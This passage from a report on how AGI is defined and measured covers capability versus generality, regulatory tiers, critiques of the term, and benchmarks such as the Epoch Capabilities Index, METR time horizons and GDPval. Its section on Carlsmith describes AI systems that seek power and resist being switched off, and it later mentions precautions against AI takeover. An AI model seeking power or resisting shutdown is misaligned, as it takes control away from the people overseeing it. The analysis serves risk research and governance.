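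The ambiguity does the most harm when somebody combines claims from different speakers. Suppose a minister hears that AGI will arrive in 2030 and that AGI will put most people out of work. The first claim may come from an engineer who means a system that passes tests of office tasks, and the second from an economist who means a system that learns any new job as easily as a person does. Even if both are right, it doesn't follow that most people will be out of work in 2030.

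But some disagreements about AGI would remain even if everyone used the same definition. The policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, basically met OpenAI's definition. Ajeya Cotra replied in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 that it did not, because it still couldn't do some useful cognitive work, such as running a vending machine at a profit. Separate words for capability and generality would not have settled that dispute, which was partly about the facts and partly about how much work counts as "most" in OpenAI's definition.

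Toner's argument also supports using more than two concepts, because the distinction between capability and generality is useful but doesn't pick out every event that people care about. She advises people who expect AI to change everything at some point to name the milestone that would cause the change. Her examples are AI that fully automates AI research, AI as adaptable as humans, AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips, and AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration. Automating AI research requires high capability in one field, while human-like adaptability is general competence. Self-sufficiency requires great breadth, including physical work. Consciousness is separate from both capability and generality.

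### Danger without full generality

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, describes a dangerous kind of system without using the concept of AGI. The part of his reasoning that bears on separate concepts runs as follows:

1. An AI system could threaten human control if it beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands how power would help those plans succeed.
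2. A system could do all this without matching people at everything.
3. So a system could threaten human control before anyone has built AGI.

Carlsmith uses the term APS systems for systems that have advanced capability, plan and are strategically aware. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. It plans if it uses a model of the world to choose and carry out actions that further its objectives. Writing an excellent business plan on request counts as planning only if the system does it to further one of those objectives. A system is strategically aware if its model lets it predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it gained more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off. AlphaGo plans but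 is not strategically aware, because its model covers only a Go board.

This combination is worrying because power is useful for almost any objective, so a capable planner whose objectives conflict with ours may try to gain and keep it.

The second premise is true, though it is easy to read too much into it. A system that can predict how people would respond if it resisted being switched off must know a good deal about computers, institutions and human behaviour. An APS system could be hopeless at cooking or composing music, but it couldn't be as narrow as a Go program. Carlsmith's argument therefore shows that danger doesn't require full generality, and leaves open how much generality it does require. (He allows an APS system to consist of many smaller systems working together, so no single component would have to be general.)

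Misuse is a clearer case of danger from capability alone. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) suggests that an expert virology system should probably face stricter rules even if it is narrow and takes no actions of its own. A malicious person can supply the goal and the plan, so the system only needs to be very good at virology to be dangerous. Rules that applied only to AGI would not cover it.

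Carlsmith admits that his standard is imprecise, because which tasks bring power depends on the society and technology of the time. He also deliberately set it low enough to include some systems that might not be very threatening, and he doubts that any capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger. Finding that a system is APS would be a reason for alarm but wouldn't prove that it could take over.

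Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AGI is not a milestone*, object that arguments of this kind confuse capability with power. A system's capability is how well it can solve specified tasks, whereas its power depends on what people allow it to do. If we refuse to let AI systems run large medical experiments on people, they can't replace medical researchers, however capable they are. The distinction is useful, and neither "capability" nor "generality" captures it. But Carlsmith is worried about systems that would work to expand their own access, so he can't assume that people will keep control of it. They disagree about whether human oversight would hold, and better terms won't settle that disagreement.

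### Rules for a combination of properties

Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, divides AGI into autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system is strong in autonomy if it can take complex real-world actions or complete tasks with many steps without much human oversight, or could easily be adapted to do so. Self-driving cars meet this standard, but GPT-4 does not. Strong generality requires a wide scope, success at tasks the system wasn't deliberately trained for, and a significant ability to learn new ones. GPT-4 has it, but AlphaFold does not. Strong intelligence, which is close to what this report calls capability, means expert-level performance at the tasks a system does best, or across a broad range of tasks if the system is general. AlphaFold meets this standard, but GPT-4 does not.

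He argues for governing these properties separately on the premises that the most acute risks come from systems that are strong in all three, that systems lacking at least one are easier to control while still providing most of the benefits, and that authorities can tell the two kinds apart. He concludes that the law should make systems that combine all three very costly to build and be more lenient with everything else.

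Aguirre would start with strict liability, under which a developer has to pay for harm even if nobody proves it was at fault. The law already treats explosives and wild animals this way. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive, or that it was safe and controllable. Licensing would follow, with requirements that depend on how many of the properties a system has. A "safety case" in this scheme is a documented argument that a system's risks are acceptably low.

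| Strong in | Examples | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | | No requirement | No requirement |
| One | AlphaFold, self-driving cars, GPT-4 | No requirement | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| Two | MuZero (generality and intelligence) | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| All three | Full AGI | Government approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing limited risk, plus requirements such as a permanent off-switch |
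| Any model above a computing limit | | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The limit in the last row is 10^27 arithmetic operations in training or 10^20 per second in use. Aguirre proposes it as a backstop, and the ban would last until governments agreed internationally to lift it.

The third premise is the weakest. A model that only answers questions can become an agent when given a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. Aguirre concedes in a footnote that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that can't easily be made autonomous. If so, few general and intelligent systems would stay passive, and so few would stay in the "two properties" row for that reason. It is also unclear where autonomy begins. Cotra wrote in January 2026 that AI agents outdid human experts at one-shot tasks but had lower success rates on long, open-ended projects. Whether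 such agents are strong in autonomy depends on how many steps count as "many".

MuZero, a DeepMind system that taught itself chess, Go, the Japanese game shogi and dozens of Atari games, raises the same difficulty as AlphaGo. Aguirre considers it strong in generality, but DeepMind trained it separately for each game. A regulator would therefore have to decide whether the learning method or the trained chess system needs the licence.

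Counting properties also doesn't always rank systems correctly. A narrow, passive virology system is strong in only one of the three, but Aguirre himself would move it to a higher tier because one ability can be dangerous enough to outweigh the lack of the other two properties.

Despite these problems, the scheme has an advantage over a simple rule against AGI. A company that wants to build a powerful system can face lighter rules by making it narrow or keeping it under close human control. If the law distinguished only between "AGI" and "not AGI", the company's main option would be to argue that its system fell just short of AGI.

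### The case for keeping one word

Although "AGI" is a vague term, people can use it to describe roughly where AI is heading, even if they disagree about the destination. Similarly, a driver leaving Chicago for the Bay Area doesn't have to know whether she will end up in Oakland or San Jose, because the directions are practically the same for about two thousand miles.

Toner accepts that "AGI" was useful in the early 2000s. AI systems then recognised postcodes or filtered spam, and the term pointed towards something much more capable and general. She compares the concept to a fuzzy cloud that looks like a single point from far away. She argues that today's best systems are inside the cloud, meeting some definitions of AGI and falling well short of others, so more precise terms are now needed.

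How much precision people need also depends on the decision. A city that is planning office towers to last fifty years may only need to know that AI could eventually do most office work, and a loose sense of "AGI" is enough for that. But a judge who has to decide whether a contract's AGI clause has taken effect needs an exact definition.

Another defence is that capability and generality rise together, so using one word for both does little harm. There is some evidence for this. Driving looks like a narrow task, but Aguirre notes that safe autonomous driving requires extensive knowledge of the world. Predicting the next word of a text also looks narrow, but doing it well requires so many different abilities that training models to do it produced surprisingly general systems. Aguirre thinks that greatly increasing any of his three properties tends to raise the others. Carlsmith similarly suggests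 that planning and strategic awareness may emerge as unintended by-products of making systems more sophisticated.

AlphaFold is evidence that a system can be very capable at some tasks without being general. It is superhuman at predicting the structure of proteins, and by Aguirre's figures it used about one hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4. Other tasks do seem to require generality. But even if capability and generality always rose together, that would be an important discovery about AI, and people would need separate words to state it.

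The third defence is that any replacement will become just as vague. Toner jokes that people coined "general-purpose artificial intelligence" after ChatGPT turned out to be general, though the new term barely differs from "artificial general intelligence". She recommends "superintelligence" for AI far beyond today's, because such AI is still distant enough for the term to be useful, but a reader replied that misleading definitions of superintelligence were already appearing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers "powerful AI". Narayanan and Kapoor observe that his description of it mixes abilities, such as proving unsolved theorems, with things a system can only do if people give it access, such as ordering materials and directing experiments.

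This warning is fair for labels but applies less to detailed descriptions. Cotra complains that "AGI" now "practically begs to be watered down" and proposes a **self-sufficient AI population** as an alternative milestone. This is a set of AI systems, together with the power plants, chip factories and robots they depend on, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She expects an ambiguous period in which people still do a few jobs and nobody knows whether the machines could manage without them. Even so, a company could not easily claim that a new chatbot had met this milestone. The milestone is too demanding to serve as an early warning, and Cotra herself says that precautions against an AI takeover shouldn't wait for it.

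### Dropping "AGI" altogether

Some critics would abandon the term "AGI" instead of defining it better. Julian Togelius (2025) argues in *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading* that AGI is undefinable. The most defensible definition he can think of is a system that can do about 90% of economically important non-physical tasks as well and as cheaply as an average professional, with very little instruction.

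He thinks even this definition fails, because the list of important tasks keeps changing. Machines took over copying manuscripts and setting type, and people found other work. He says the definition, read literally, implies that we have already reached AGI several times. If the list contains only the tasks of January 2025, AGI will mean something else next year. If it includes every task that will ever become important, nobody can test a system without waiting decades to see what those tasks are.

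Togelius too quickly dismisses a list of tasks tied to a particular year. Economists routinely compare incomes in the prices of a chosen year, and the comparison remains meaningful after prices change. A definition based on the tasks of 2025 would likewise mean the same thing in 2035, though people might care about it less. His objection to the open-ended list is stronger, because it concerns general competence, which no fixed list can capture. Goldfeder and colleagues similarly object that testing a system against the definition in OpenAI's charter would require an ever-growing set of benchmarks. They prefer definitions based on learning because an evaluator can measure how fast a system adapts to new tasks, though the evaluator would still have to choose those tasks.

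This criticism also applies to capability-focused terms. Carlsmith's "advanced capability" refers to tasks that bring power in today's world, and those tasks change over time, so the term also needs a date. Togelius's complaint that "AGI" makes progress sound like a single event applies to any term with a threshold, including "transformative AI". But his complaint about laziness applies much less to a claim such as "this system finds software flaws better than the best human experts", which specifies a task and a level of performance.

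Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, focus more on who benefits from the term "AGI". They call it a vague signifier for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance, and say that it helps technology executives avoid accountability while collecting private investment and public money. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, has said that we needn't worry about the climate emissions of AI systems because AGI will solve climate change, which excuses present harm with an unspecified future benefit.

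A term can suit its promoters and still have a clear meaning, though. Hanna and Bender acknowledge that the leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, which tied AGI to $100 billion in profit, defined it much better than usual, and that definition was no less convenient for the companies. Opponents of the companies use the term too. Aguirre uses it to argue that governments should stop them from building AGI at all, although Hanna and Bender regard prophecies of doom as part of the same myth. Hanna and Bender's criticism applies equally to "superintelligence" and "powerful AI", and they say that "AI" inspired the same awe until marketers overused it. A narrow claim about capability is harder to exploit because outsiders can check it.

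In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) object to AGI as the goal that guides a whole field. They identify six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. These are an illusion of consensus, bad science, political choices disguised as technical ones, goals determined by luck and money, the exclusion of many people and disciplines that ought to help choose those goals, and "generality debt". The last is named by analogy with shortcuts in software that make more work for programmers later. Researchers who promise a general system can put off deciding what it should be good at and for whom. They can also avoid saying what they mean by "general". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues count eight senses of the word in use, from the variety of tasks a system can do to whether its performance surprises people.

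Of the traps, only generality debt is specific to generality, and separating breadth from general competence would partly address it. People who talk only about capability can still fall into the others. It is a value judgment, for example, to count skill at hacking as "advanced" but not skill at caring for the elderly. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give the pursuit of top benchmark scores as an example of a badly chosen goal, and that pursuit is, if anything, a more direct danger for people who define progress as capability.

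Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit that a better account of AGI might avoid the traps. But they want researchers to pursue many specific goals, whereas people usually want AGI as a goal because it would unify the field. They also expect the word's cultural associations to encourage hype however carefully anyone defines it. These are good reasons not to organise a field around AGI, but weaker reasons to stop using the term, since a laboratory could pursue many specific goals and still test its systems against a stated definition. If the field wants a single goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues propose the support and benefit of human beings. That may well be a better goal than AGI, but people would find it even harder to agree on when it had been achieved.

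## How is the level of capability measured?

You can't tell much about a system's capability from a score of 80% unless you know how hard the test was. A ten-year-old can score higher on a spelling test than a linguistics professor does on an organic chemistry exam. A measure of capability therefore needs a way to place tasks on a scale of difficulty. Some researchers infer difficulty from how AI models perform, and others from how long the work takes people. Another approach is to skip difficulty and ask whether a system's work is as good as what a paid professional delivered.

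### Putting different tests on one scale

**Item response theory** is a set of statistical methods that examiners use to compare people who answered different questions. It gives each person an ability and each question (or "item") a difficulty, and estimates both from the record of right and wrong answers. In a common version, the probability of a correct answer is

P(correct) = σ(*a* × (ability − difficulty)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

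The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. The slope *a* determines how sharply the probability rises as ability passes difficulty.

The same idea works for whole tests. Suppose Ann scores 60% on one test and Ben scores 60% on another, while Cara takes both and gets 80% on Ann's and 40% on Ben's. Ben's test must be harder, so his 60% is the better result. If both tests have a slope of 1, Cara's ability is about 1.4 units above the difficulty of Ann's test and 0.4 units below the difficulty of Ben's. Ben's test is therefore about 1.8 units harder, and Ben is about 1.8 units more able than Ann, even though they took different tests.

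Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied this method to AI. Their formula for the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is its slope. They used average benchmark scores because results on individual questions are often unavailable. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings, and a computer searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced them. Only differences between capability and difficulty affect the predictions, so the zero point is arbitrary. They set it at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common sense.

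On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) 1.97 and GPT-5 2.65. The table applies the formula to three invented benchmarks, each with a slope of 4.

| Difficulty of benchmark | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 17% | 47% | 93% |
| 4 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.4% |

Only the middle benchmark clearly separates the models. The easiest one shows **saturation**, which means that scores are so close to the maximum that they no longer show which model is better. Most AI benchmarks saturate within months or years of their release. Researchers can keep measuring models on a common scale by switching to harder benchmarks, as long as enough models have taken both the old ones and the new.

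The hardest benchmark has the opposite problem. When every model scores near zero, nobody can tell whether a benchmark is slightly or vastly beyond them. Ho and colleagues suspected that they had overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. One of the hardest on their list was FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship, had scored 97.6% on a corrected version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

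Epoch AI, the research organisation where several of the study's authors work, uses the same method for its continuously updated Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The best score was 142.7 in December 2024, when OpenAI released o1, and 147.1 in April 2025, when it released o1's successor, o3. Epoch AI's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra lists that model's score as 167. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length before answering.

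ECI scores have no maximum and are meaningful only in comparison with one another. For example, Astra is 17 points ahead of GPT-5, a slightly smaller gap than the 20 points between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Small gaps are less reliable because each score is an estimate. The 90% confidence interval for o3 (145.3 to 148.5) overlaps with that for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (142.6 to 147.3, with a central estimate of 144.6).

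The method assumes that one number can summarise a model's abilities, which Ho and colleagues call a simplification. The result also depends on which benchmarks are included. Theirs probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own domain. The ECI therefore mixes capability with breadth. Epoch's separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity come closer to measuring capability in a particular domain.

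### Faulty questions and leaked answers

A common scale has the same faults as the tests it is built from. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 10% of the questions on the middle benchmark in the table. A perfect model would score 90%, and the formula would give it a capability of 2.55, which is lower than GPT-5's.

SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of programming, asks models to fix real bugs in published software. OpenAI audited 138 of its problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had test cases that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Those 138 problems were 27.6% of the benchmark, so at least 16% of the whole set was faulty. Such faults distort the scores of strong models most, because most of the problems these models still fail may be faulty.

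**Contamination**, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, usually raises scores, so a high score may reflect memory. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on one cybersecurity benchmark but only 39% after the test's makers rebuilt it without historical vulnerabilities, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Memory is a natural explanation for the drop, though the new items may also have been harder.

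Developers can also train a model to do well on a popular benchmark without copying any of its questions. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, do this more aggressively. If so, these models are further behind the best closed models than their scores suggest. Because developers can publish only their good results, Epoch runs some tests itself and collects other results from independent leaderboards.

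### How long a task can a model finish?

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled human. A model's **time horizon** is the length of task, measured this way, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the time horizon is not how long the model itself works.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Finding and fixing a fault in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. One of the longest, making a program that tests trading strategies run thirty times faster, takes eight hours.

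To time the tasks, METR had skilled people attempt most of them, in over 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which a few very slow people affect less than they would an ordinary average. For 21 tasks the researchers had to estimate the length. Each AI agent then attempted every task about eight times, and the researchers fitted this curve to its successes and failures:

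P(success) = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon and β is the slope. When *t* equals *h*, the part in brackets is zero, so the predicted success rate is 50%.

The formula closely resembles the one used in item response theory, with log *h* as ability and log *t* as difficulty. But METR sets the difficulties in advance from human timings, so a model's horizon doesn't depend on how other models performed. METR also fits one slope per model, whereas item response theory fits one per question. Horizons are measured in hours and minutes, which are easier to interpret than ECI points, but the method assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for machines.

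The two measures mostly agree. Ho and colleagues predicted the logarithm of a model's time horizon from its capability with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). Their equation, horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C_m − 4.58), where C_m is the model's capability, gives 108 minutes for o3. METR originally measured about 110.

### What the slope reveals

METR originally estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%. These two figures are enough to calculate the slope of the fitted curve relating success rate to task length.

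Each success rate can be converted into a logit, the natural logarithm of the odds. At 50% the odds are 1 to 1 and the logit is 0. At 80% the odds are 4 to 1 and the logit is 1.39. The logit therefore falls by 1.39 as task length increases from 27 minutes to 289 minutes, which is 3.42 doublings, since log₂(289/27) = 3.42. The slope is 1.39 / 3.42, or about 0.4 logits per doubling, which means the odds of success fall by about a third each time the task length doubles.

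| Human time for the task | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 40 hours | 22% |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 11% |

This curve is very flat. The last two rows extend it beyond the longest tasks in the suite, so they only illustrate its shape. Extending it toward shorter tasks gives a 99% time horizon of about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result. The 80% horizon was typically four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon for the models in the original paper, but almost eleven times shorter for Claude Opus 4.5.

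With this slope, a model that improved from 50% to 60% on tasks of a given length would have doubled its horizon, so a doubled horizon can be a smaller change than it sounds. A modest error in measuring success rates would also shift the horizon a lot.

A flat curve also means that the time a task takes people is only a rough guide to whether a model will succeed at it. The model's results on a given task can still be consistent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who gives a model the same kind of task every day may therefore see it succeed almost always or almost never, and can't predict which from the horizon.

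### Where the ruler runs out

In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models with a new suite of tasks and new testing software, and the 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 rose to 320 minutes. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake, which reduced the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic (June 2026) cites much longer METR horizons for later models: about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

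When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. This is another case of saturation, because the suite has too few long tasks to separate the best models. Long tasks are expensive to make because people have to complete them too. Kwa and colleagues report that people often succeeded less than half the time on the longer ones. A task's length is based only on successful attempts, which leaves out people who would have needed much longer, so it may understate the task's difficulty.

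Kwa and colleagues used the same method to calculate a time horizon for the human testers. It came to only about an hour and a half, although METR paid the testers for up to eight hours per task. The researchers think this figure is artificially low because the pay scheme rewarded people for abandoning a difficult task and moving on. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't show that a model outperforms a skilled programmer.

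METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes skilled people who are new to it, as a freelancer would be. In a small experiment on real faults in METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. AI success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. An eight-hour horizon is therefore closer to a newcomer's day of work than to an experienced employee's.

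A more basic objection is that METR chose tasks that a computer can score. These tasks need a precise goal and a clear test of success, which much real work lacks. They also involve no other people or AI agents, rarely penalize a single mistake, and mostly take place in an environment that doesn't change while the agent works. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness" and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. However, performance improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks. METR later found that AI agents scored substantially lower when their work was judged on overall quality instead of by automatic tests alone.

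The harness also affects the results. OpenAI's o1 struggled to use tools in METR's basic harness, so the researchers gave it another one. In one design, the model proposes six possible commands, rates them, and runs the highest-rated one. METR tries out its harness on a small set of practice tasks before the real test. Adapting the harness to each model gives it a fairer chance to show what it can do, but it also means that some differences between models' scores may come from the harnesses. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar games, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same day, according to the ARC Prize Foundation (September 2026).

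### Is the work good enough to pay for?

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's test of professional work. It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output, and its tasks are based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years of experience. People compare the AI's work with a human expert's work on the same task. This lets the test include work that has no single right answer, such as a marketing plan, which would be hard to grade automatically.

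Futurism's *PhD-Level Liar* reports that in the first GDPval results, graders rated the work of GPT-5, in its high-effort setting, as good as or better than the expert's in just over 40% of comparisons. The figure for the older GPT-4o was 13.7%. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 had reached about 71%, according to DevContentOps' *OpenAI Unveils GPT-5.2* (2025). OpenAI defines AGI by economically valuable work, but it published no GDPval score when it launched GPT-6 Astra, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*.

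If ties count as successes, a GDPval score just above 50% doesn't show that an AI has overtaken the expert. Suppose the two are equally good, and graders prefer each 40% of the time and can't choose in the other 20%. The AI would then score 60%. GDPval scores also depend on test conditions. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did better with more context, a more elaborate harness, or more time to reason.

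*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, sets a more demanding test. AI agents are given projects that freelancers have already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, game development and video animation. People then compare the agent's finished project with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The best agent in the original study met this standard on 2.5% of projects.

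The newest results are much higher. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3% for that model, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic published these figures to promote its own product, so they deserve some caution, but even the lower ones are a large rise in about a year.

Models do much better on GDPval than on the Remote Labor Index, probably in part because a client has to accept a freelance project as a whole. If an AI does each of a project's ten parts acceptably 90% of the time, independently of the others, all ten will be acceptable only 35% of the time. Freelance projects may also require animations or 3D models, which are harder for a language model to produce and check than a written report.

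Human judgment avoids the bias towards tasks that are easy to score, but the method of judging can change the ranking. Anthropic's table includes AA-Briefcase, a test of office work that is scored both against a fixed checklist and by an Elo rating, which comes from head-to-head comparisons, as in chess. Gemini 4 Carbon, a Google model, scores slightly higher than Claude Opus 5.5 on the checklist, 61.8% to 61.2%. But its Elo rating is 189 points lower, which by the usual formula means losing about three comparisons in four. The checklist apparently omits much of what makes work better.

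### Capability is not yet economic impact

A model could score 100% on both tests and still fall short of transformative AI, which requires an actual effect on the world. These tests show only that a system could do some paid work under test conditions. Whether that changes the economy also depends on costs, laws, and how firms organise their work.

The success rate at which a model becomes useful varies enormously from job to job, because it depends on how long the model's work takes to check and how long a person would take to do the job. In METR's experiment with its own software, maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to review an AI's attempted repair. If a maintainer could make the repair in five minutes, letting the AI try first would take 3.5 minutes of review, plus the original five whenever it failed, so it would save time only if the AI succeeded more than 70% of the time.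 If the repair would take a maintainer four hours and the review still took 3.5 minutes, a success rate of 1.5% would be enough, though reviewing four hours of work would normally take longer.

Work that AI can't do also limits the gains. If an AI did 90% of an accountant's work instantly but she had to do the rest, she could serve at most ten times as many clients. She would probably gain much less, because she would have to find those clients and they would have to trust the result. The remaining 10% may also be work that the tests leave out, such as persuading a client to hand over missing receipts.

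Economic impact can also come before human-level capability. A system that does mediocre translations almost for free may transform a market that excellent but expensive translators never reached. Patwardhan and colleagues examined a less extreme case, in which people supervise models that do tasks more cheaply and quickly than an unaided expert. A firm could profit from this even if the AI's work often needed correction. Researchers have to look at output, prices and employment to find out whether such gains are changing the economy, because no test of a model can measure these.

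## How is breadth of ability measured?

Anyone who measures the breadth of an AI system has to choose which domains to test and how to combine the scores, and researchers disagree about both. The organisers of a decathlon face the same two choices, which strongly influence who wins. A decathlete who can't swim loses nothing, because swimming isn't an event, and the table that converts results into points determines how far an excellent long jump makes up for a poor discus throw.

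### A stated level on most tasks

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) is probably the best-known scheme. It sorts AI systems by performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people. Generality, which this report calls breadth, is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a chosen level of performance. The scheme covers only non-physical tasks.

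| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | | Calculator software | Online services that pass tasks to human workers |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
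| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

From level 2 upwards, the comparison is with adults who have the relevant skill, so writing in English is judged only against people who are literate and fluent in English. Todd points out in *Do we already have AGI?* that employers fill most jobs with specialists rather than people picked at random, which is a good reason for this choice. However, the bar then varies by task. Nearly every adult can describe a photograph of a kitchen, so the median "skilled adult" for that task is an ordinary person, but few can read an X-ray, so the median for that task is a medical professional.

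To earn a general rating, a system must reach the required level on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues judged that the language models of 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other things, including mathematics and getting facts right, so they rated them Emerging overall. (The 2025 update of the paper kept that rating, according to Todd.)

Morris and colleagues don't specify what fraction of tasks counts as "most" or which tasks to include, and they acknowledge that nobody can classify systems unambiguously without a standard set. If "most" means more than half, a system that is Competent at 51 tasks out of 100 and useless at the other 49 is a Competent AGI, while a system that is superhuman at 49 tasks and Emerging at the rest is not. The general column also requires metacognitive abilities, such as learning new skills or knowing when to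 ask for help, so a system might fail to qualify as general however many tasks it can already do.

The scheme has six levels of performance but only two of generality. It classes both AlphaGo and Siri as narrow, although Siri can do many more kinds of thing. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) criticises this kind of binary split and divides generality into five grades. It profiles AI agents by their generality, autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity, and includes profiles of AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, and a Waymo self-driving car.

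The Waymo car shows why intermediate grades help. It has to recognise cyclists, predict what pedestrians will do and plan a route, but it can't draft a letter. It is broader than AlphaGo and narrower than ChatGPT, yet a scheme with only two columns has to group it with one or the other. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn, in discussing autonomy, that rules without gradations can burden some systems unnecessarily and leave dangerous gaps in the oversight of others, and the same seems true of breadth. But finer grades still require deciding where one domain stops and the next begins, such as whether driving is one domain or five, and the same sort of question made counting uses unreliable.

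### Ten domains from intelligence testing

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as wide-ranging and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of domains from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human abilities, which psychologists developed through more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method that groups together tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory has a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and short-term memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Almost all the major IQ tests that psychologists give one-to-one now follow it, explicitly or implicitly.

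*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a review of definitions of AGI, points out that borrowing the list of domains from psychologists prevents anyone from quietly dropping a domain after a favourite model fails it, because they settled the list beforehand.

Hendrycks and colleagues use ten domains worth 10 points each. Each domain has several parts, with tasks adapted from tests for people.

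| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in probability | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that satisfies several constraints | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
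| Long-term memory storage | Recall the plot of a film watched last weekend | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
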